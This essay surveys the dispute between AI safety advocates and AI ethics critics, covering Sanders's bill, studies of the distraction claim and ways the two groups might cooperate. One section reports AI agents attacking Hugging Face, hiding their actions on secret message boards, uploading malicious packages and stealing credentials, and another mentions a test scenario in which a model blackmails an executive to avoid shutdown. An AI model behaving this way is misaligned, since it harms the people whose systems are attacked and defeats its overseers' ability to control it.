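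Bender's objection to a treaty was weaker. She argued that nuclear treaties bind governments over their own weapons, while an AI treaty would have them make promises about private companies. But governments made such promises in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to restrict ozone-damaging chemicals made by private companies.

Maréchal also argued that progressives should not ally with safety advocates. Sanders dislikes the technology companies, and effective altruists are fighting the industry's right-wing supporters, but in her view having a common opponent does not make them allies. She pointed to effective altruists' spending on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Tegmark, by contrast, welcomed what he called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition".

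That September, the socialist magazine Jacobin published Seymour's essay and, a day later, a reply to the criti-hype argument by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips admits that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom came to nothing, but points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf eventually comes. Phillips argues that a plausible motive for exaggeration is no substitute for examining the evidence, and that many of those asking for precautions have nothing to sell, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to banks. Phillips adds that someone can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still expect it to cause disasters.

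Garrison Lovely had already offered a way to combine the two positions in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which argues that managing existential risk will require confronting the industry's concentrated power. Sanders was making much the same case. Bender thinks he wants to ban something imaginary, while the libertarian magazine Reason attacked him for the opposite reason. Its article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits his bill would ban.

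### What models did in 2026

Some of what was said on the podcast was soon out of date. When Krueger said in April that the leading companies used AI to write almost all their code and were starting to automate research, Hanna answered "that's bullshit". AI now writes most of those companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Maréchal spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the fear of AI taking over, but there is no such consensus. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5%.

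Bender and Hanna had better grounds for distrusting benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They were discussing SWE-bench, a programming test on which scores rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check whether a model has already seen the answers, so a high score may be a poor measure of how well it does ordinary work. Bender also pointed out that a famous case of a model blackmailing an executive to avoid being shut down came from researchers' fictional scenario.

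These objections do not apply to the attack on Hugging Face in July, because it was real. According to Futrelle, OpenAI and outside investigators disclosed a month later that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated the attack and tried to hide what they had done. The agents had set up secret message boards, where they left tens of thousands of messages. Agents from OpenAI also reached RubyGems, a store of code that programmers around the world rely on. The researchers who discovered this said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords and other credentials, but OpenAI called those actions "benign".

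Safety advocates worry mainly about what AI systems do, and that worry does not require the systems to be conscious. Seymour argues that a language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that it has no continuing existence. That may be right about the model's inner life, but a thermostat keeps a room warm without wanting to, and the agents broke into computers whether or not they wanted anything. Their message boards also stored plans outside any single model, so the attack could continue though no single agent remembered all of it.

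After the attack, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss loss of control as science fiction on the grounds that chatbots only predict words. But the attack did not prove that superintelligence is near or that extinction is likely. Futrelle notes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but this was a personal impression.

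Bender and Hanna's argument about responsibility has become more convincing since July. OpenAI's managers decided to run the agents, and its staff built the test environment that failed to contain them. A law that treated the attack as the work of a rogue machine would excuse both groups. Someone could accept everything in the outside report and still agree with Hanna that the first people to question are those who chose to run the system.

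### What safety advocates say about their critics

Safety advocates also distrust the critics, and their most common complaint is that critics reject technical evidence without examining it. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) found four left-wing American magazines describing language models in nearly the same way, as programs that predict or rearrange words without understanding them. He traces the idea largely to Bender and suggests that it was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were more of a toy. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman similarly complains that when the argument that models are just parrots stops working, people who deny AI's importance switch to calling it a financial bubble.

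Investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works, as they did with railways, so calling AI a bubble is not necessarily an evasion. But Kagan-Kans has identified a real problem. If people assume that AI will stay weak, they will not prepare for what employers and governments could do with strong AI, and low-paid workers would probably be among the first to suffer for it.

Critics have good reason to be cautious about the evidence because AI companies produce or control much of it. The outside investigators could describe the July attack in detail partly because OpenAI brought them in. This is a reason to demand compulsory access for independent evaluators, as the September letter to the Senate did, but it does not justify ignoring the results that evaluators have already published.

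Häggström complains that critics seldom say which step in the argument for existential risk is wrong. He breaks the argument into separate claims about whether machines far more capable than people are possible, how soon developers could build them, and what goals they might have. Critics could dispute any of these claims, but in his experience they usually compare the whole argument to science fiction. Seymour is an exception, since he attacks the idea that models have goals.

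Safety advocates also object to attacks on their motives and character, and the podcast contains many. Bender said that people should stop calling Sanders's guests scientists, although one of them, Tegmark, is a physics professor. Maréchal suggested that Krueger was thrilled by the prospect of extinction. Such mockery may entertain people who already agree, but it gives Krueger no reason to listen when Hanna makes a good point about responsibility.

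Häggström does some of this himself. He suggests that critics dismiss existential risk partly because of their politics, since people used to thinking about privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. He calls this speculation, but it explains away an opponent's view much as the TESCREAL argument does. He also overlooks a reply that many decolonial critics would make, that disasters have rarely harmed everyone equally.

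The complaint that critics reject partial victories has less support. The Transparency Coalition supported SB 53 despite its weaknesses, and Muldowney endorsed Sanders's labour proposals in the same article that mocked his fear of superintelligence. Refusing a partial victory is also sometimes sensible because it would require giving up too much. Safety advocates have refused some too. Brad Carson, for example, opposed Trahan's June draft because he wanted to protect the state laws.

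## What studies show about competition and cooperation between the groups

Much of the distrust comes from the claim that focusing on existential risk diverts attention and resources from present harms. If this is true, safety advocates succeed at their critics' expense, and the critics have little reason to help them. Some researchers have tested parts of the claim, and others have counted papers and co-authors to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are.

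### What the distraction claim says

People who make the claim may mean any of these:

- Public attention: people who hear about extinction worry less about biased software, surveillance or bad working conditions.
- Money: donors and governments spend money on existential risk that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.
- Lawmakers' time: legislators and officials write rules for future dangers when they would otherwise have written rules for present ones.

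Every version of the claim that extinction warnings divert resources from other AI concerns is hard to test, because it compares the real world with one in which nobody gave those warnings. Safety groups have far more money than their critics, but that does not prove the critics would otherwise have received it. A donor who has never cared about biased hiring software might have given the money to malaria programs instead.

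In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. As they reconstruct it, such talk distracts through four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported. Risto Uuk has a stake in that conclusion because he works for the Future of Life Institute and co-wrote its position paper on the EU's AI Act.

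Their best points are about causes. The success of ChatGPT explains better than warnings about extinction why investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the dangers.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a decolonial version of the claim. It does not dismiss existential risk entirely, but argues that when wealthy groups in the global North emphasise it, they intensify investment in the digital economy, with "colonial injustices as collaterals". On this view, the people who lose most may be those who live near a mine or label data for a living, and lawmakers may never have paid attention to them.

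### Experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe draw public attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

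Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each of several outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, out of 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
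| AI's capability to cause them, out of 10 | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, out of 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, out of 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers would be negative. Only one is negative, and it just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The fall disappeared when they repeated the question with more people in Study 3. The only significant change in the table is the rise of 0.18 in Study 1. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants still considered immediate harms more likely.

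This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not stop people from caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about public debate as a whole, because participants could rate every danger highly, while editors have limited space and must choose between stories. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, while critics are worried about years of coverage.

Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around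 documented harms. This could happen even if the public remained as worried about those harms as before.

### Money and lawmakers' time

No comparable experiment has tested effects on funding. Grants to the best-known critics did not collapse after the warnings of spring 2023. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, and other foundations have since made much larger pledges to similar causes. But nobody knows what the critics would have received without the warnings. They might have received less, if some foundations gave money because the safety movement's influence alarmed them.

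Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the same year he signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that lawmakers can find time for both kinds of danger, but not whether they would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

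Some evidence supports the critics here. Three of the four roundtables on risk at the Bletchley summit covered subjects related to existential risk. The EU's code of practice is also firmer on loss of control than on discrimination, but safety advocates may not be to blame for that difference, since Meta and other companies were lobbying to weaken the whole code.

Swoboda and his co-authors accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent a loss of control, so a regulator with few staff might have to choose between the two goals. The distraction claim is therefore weak when it concerns public worry, but neither proven nor disproven when it concerns money or lawmakers' time.

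### How often the two fields write together

The groups may have little contact even if they are not taking resources from each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using papers from twelve large conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics and security. They searched 102,329 papers published since 2020 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers.

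Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorships that join two people from the same field. For example, if five pairs of co-authors both work on safety, three pairs both work on ethics, and two pairs have one of each, homophily is 80%. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1%, and concluded that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

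That conclusion depends on how the analyst classifies people who work in both fields. Suppose the example also included a researcher who has written about deceptive AI models and biased hiring software, and who has five co-authors in safety. Homophily would fall to 8 out of 15, or 53%, if her five pairs counted as crossing between fields. It would stay at 80% if she were left out, and rise to 13 out of 15, or 87%, if she were classified as a safety researcher.

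Roytburg and Miller label 51% of the authors with at least two papers as "mixed", so it matters a great deal how they counted them. They do not explain their method, but it can be inferred from their other results. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. If every collaboration is either within one of the two fields or between them, there are about 2.77 collaborations within safety and 2.14 within ethics for each one between the fields. That puts 4.91 out of every 5.91 collaborations within one field, which is exactly 83.1% and leaves no room for a separate group of mixed authors.

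Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. If they left out the mixed authors, the figure covers fewer than half of the repeat authors and omits the people most likely to connect the fields. If they assigned each one to a field, some of the collaborations counted as within one field are between people who publish in both. The study therefore does not show that four in five collaborations are between specialists. The divide is probably still real, because only about half of the collaborations would stay within one field if people ignored field when choosing co-authors.

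Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the links between the fields are fragile. They write in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of these links, but their detailed results are about authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The whole network depends on a few very well-connected people, and this has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

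Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, which Roytburg and Miller emphasise is below the 21.5% they would expect by chance. More surprisingly, chains of that length connect only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs. On average, then, an ethics researcher is slightly closer to the safety field than to the rest of AI ethics. This suggests that AI ethics is several loosely connected groups, which fits Bristow and colleagues' argument that there are more than two camps.

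### What the two fields write about

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the subjects of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. One of them read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. The table gives some of the results.

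| | Mostly in AI ethics | In both fields | Mostly in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Unequal effects of climate damage, management of workers by algorithm, data collection without consent | Models that nobody can explain, poor tests, weak governance, secrecy about training data, malicious use | AI that improves itself, AI agents that collude, models whose stated reasoning is not their real reasoning |
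| Remedies | Involving the people affected, finding and reducing bias | Learning what people value, preventing misuse, explaining how models work | Monitoring a model's written reasoning, tracing its internal workings |

The two fields sometimes study the same subject for different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations that help hold someone responsible when a system fails, for instance by letting a person who was refused a loan challenge the decision. Safety researchers want explanations that help them prevent failures. A single method might serve both purposes, but a company could satisfy one group and ignore the other.

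Concern about power appears in both AI safety and AI ethics papers, under different names. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list AI-assisted coups among the safety risks, and the abuse of crowdworkers and data labourers among the ethics risks. A researcher who reads only one field's papers could easily miss the other field's concerns about power.

AI safety and AI ethics papers have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. This may mean that safety researchers now take more interest in social problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest that the papers may be starting to sound alike because more scientists are using AI to write.

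### How the safety field grew

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why safety researchers mostly work with one another. The paper describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four activities that hold this community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

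They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group on books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the discussions online, and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. By then the community has influenced the student's moral views, career and reading. The student might never meet an ethics researcher, and could end up with no co-authors among them without disliking them.

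Grants helped the community grow, including some in 2022 from the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed and her co-authors think this background matters for judging the field's claims, because what its members claim to know is closely tied to their moral convictions.

The same could be true of the critics. AI ethics has its own conferences, foundations and friendships, but Ahmed and her co-authors did not set out to study them in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no equivalent research on AI ethics. Without such research, readers may get the impression that only AI safety is a social circle.

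### What these studies leave out

None of this research measures decolonial critics directly. Both studies that count papers divide them into AI ethics and AI safety, and count any decolonial work they include as ethics. "Digital colonialism" is one of the 102 ethics terms that Roytburg and Miller used, but they do not report on it separately. Counts of conference papers can also miss writers such as Couldry and Mejias, who set out their theory in a book. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed only Americans and Britons, so their results do not show what people in Kenya or Chile worry about.

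The studies also leave out lobbying. Public Citizen and Encode both signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate, but people who draft such letters rarely need to write a machine-learning paper together, and co-authors may disagree about legislation. A better study of cooperation would record which organisations signed the same letters, testified for the same bills and kept supporting each other after amendments. It would also include a category for decolonial groups and distinguish groups that refused to sign from those that were not asked.

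### Four ways to handle the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which people respond to the disagreement:

- In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. Much of the argument about TESCREAL is like this.
- In disengagement, they avoid the disagreement, for example by answering a question about power with a call to get back to technical work.
- In compartmentalised coexistence, they share a venue or a cause but keep separate agendas. The 2023 campaigns on the EU's AI Act mostly fit this description.
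- In critical bridging, they say openly where they disagree and work together on problems they share.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging and suggest starting with shared problems instead of trying to merge communities or philosophies. Roytburg and Miller similarly want a test that checks whether a model both resists misuse and treats groups fairly, and conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together.

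Such projects could build trust between researchers, but would not directly give either group more influence over companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that confrontation can also help by exposing hidden assumptions about whose evidence counts, and that they may have underestimated its value where compromise would weaken regulation.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Political cooperation may need less common ground than joint research does. Constitutional lawyers use the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for a decision that people support for different reasons. Such agreements are useful when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached one, and since 2021 some AI policy researchers have recommended them to people who disagree about long-term risk.

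In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences cooperated in a similar way. They agreed on specific policy goals and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists. Their work helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

The supporters of SB 1047 also had an agreement of this kind, since each could give its own reasons for backing the bill. Such an agreement is weaker once lawmakers start to amend a bill, because partners who never discussed their reasons may discover that they disagree about whether to accept it without audits. The approach works best for a single clear demand, such as stopping Congress from overriding state laws.

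### Treating concentrated power as the common cause

A more ambitious argument is that the groups already agree on the cause of the harm. Whether AI is a "stochastic parrot" or close to superintelligence, a few companies decide what to build and everyone else bears the risk. If so, the groups can work together to slow those companies down, reduce hype and demand public scrutiny without settling the scientific dispute.

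This gives safety advocates a reason to care about company power before any disaster happens, and gives critics a reason to welcome allies who want to restrain the same companies. But the argument explains some harms better than others. A small software firm can sell a city a biased system for allocating welfare, and a government can misuse a model without any help from its maker. The argument also makes it easy to overlook the disagreement over whether a few careful developers would be safer than many careless ones.

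### Joining against industry lobbying

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* (2024), whose author considers himself part of the safety community, argues that both groups want some regulation while much of the industry is trying to prevent it. It counts thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta alone. Since both groups had supported the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order, the article suggests they could campaign together for compulsory testing and more democratic oversight.

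He also noticed that the distraction claim can serve a company's interests. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said people should focus on current problems instead of "speculative future risks". This means a company can use either group's argument against the other, but it does not make the distraction claim false.

The AI industry looked more united in 2024 than it does now. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI now fund opposing campaigns, and decolonial AI critics and AI safety advocates may no longer agree on who their opponent is.

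### AlgorithmWatch's condition

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, takes both present and long-term risks seriously. They think work on the two kinds of risk could inform each other, but that longtermist calculations prevent this because "one framework is designed to override the other".

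Loi and his co-authors also think such calculations overlook slower routes to disaster. For example, governments that violate human rights may weaken democracy, which may leave their countries unable to cooperate with others when a catastrophe threatens. They consider this as plausible as an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, but harder to model. Safety advocates who fear gradual disempowerment might well agree.

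AlgorithmWatch advises beginning with rights and accountability, and using forecasts only where they do not crowd out justice and autonomy. It develops ways to assess a system's effects on people's rights, and investigates data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. This programme is closer to decolonial concerns than the other proposals are. A group that wants incident reports because AI agents broke into other companies' computers could easily meet the condition on forecasts, so that condition rules out fewer partners than it might seem to.

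### The risk of absorption

One objection to all these proposals is that the richer partner will absorb the poorer one. Safety groups have more staff to draft bills and attend meetings, so they would probably decide what a joint campaign asks for. A small organisation that works with data labellers could lend the campaign its credibility and then have its demands dropped in the first negotiation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of a milder form of this, in which people mention the other side's concerns as cover without changing what they do.

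The evidence from legislation is mixed. SB 1047 lost its rules on cloud prices, which mattered most to the anti-monopoly sponsor, but SB 53 later lost the outside audits that safety groups wanted. Both changes were mainly concessions to industry opponents, not to the coalition's richer partner. The September 2026 letter fits the objection better, because the groups that signed it left out wages and competition from the start.

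Research shows that safety papers have become more like ethics papers, more than the reverse. If this reflects a real change of interests, the poorer field, ethics, has influenced the richer one. But safety laboratories could still take up a subject such as data labellers' working conditions without hiring or citing the people who first documented it.

Smaller groups can protect themselves to some extent. They can write their own letters of support, as the backers of SB 1047 did, and say in advance which concessions would make them withdraw. They can also ask to do some of the drafting and for money to pay staff to do it, although taking money from a safety funder would create another kind of dependence. Bristow and colleagues particularly value "surprising validators", people whose support for the other side is persuasive because it is unexpected. Dan Hendrycks was one when he signed AI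 Now's brief in 2023. A critic can likewise support a safety bill without joining a coalition, and remain free to oppose later ones.
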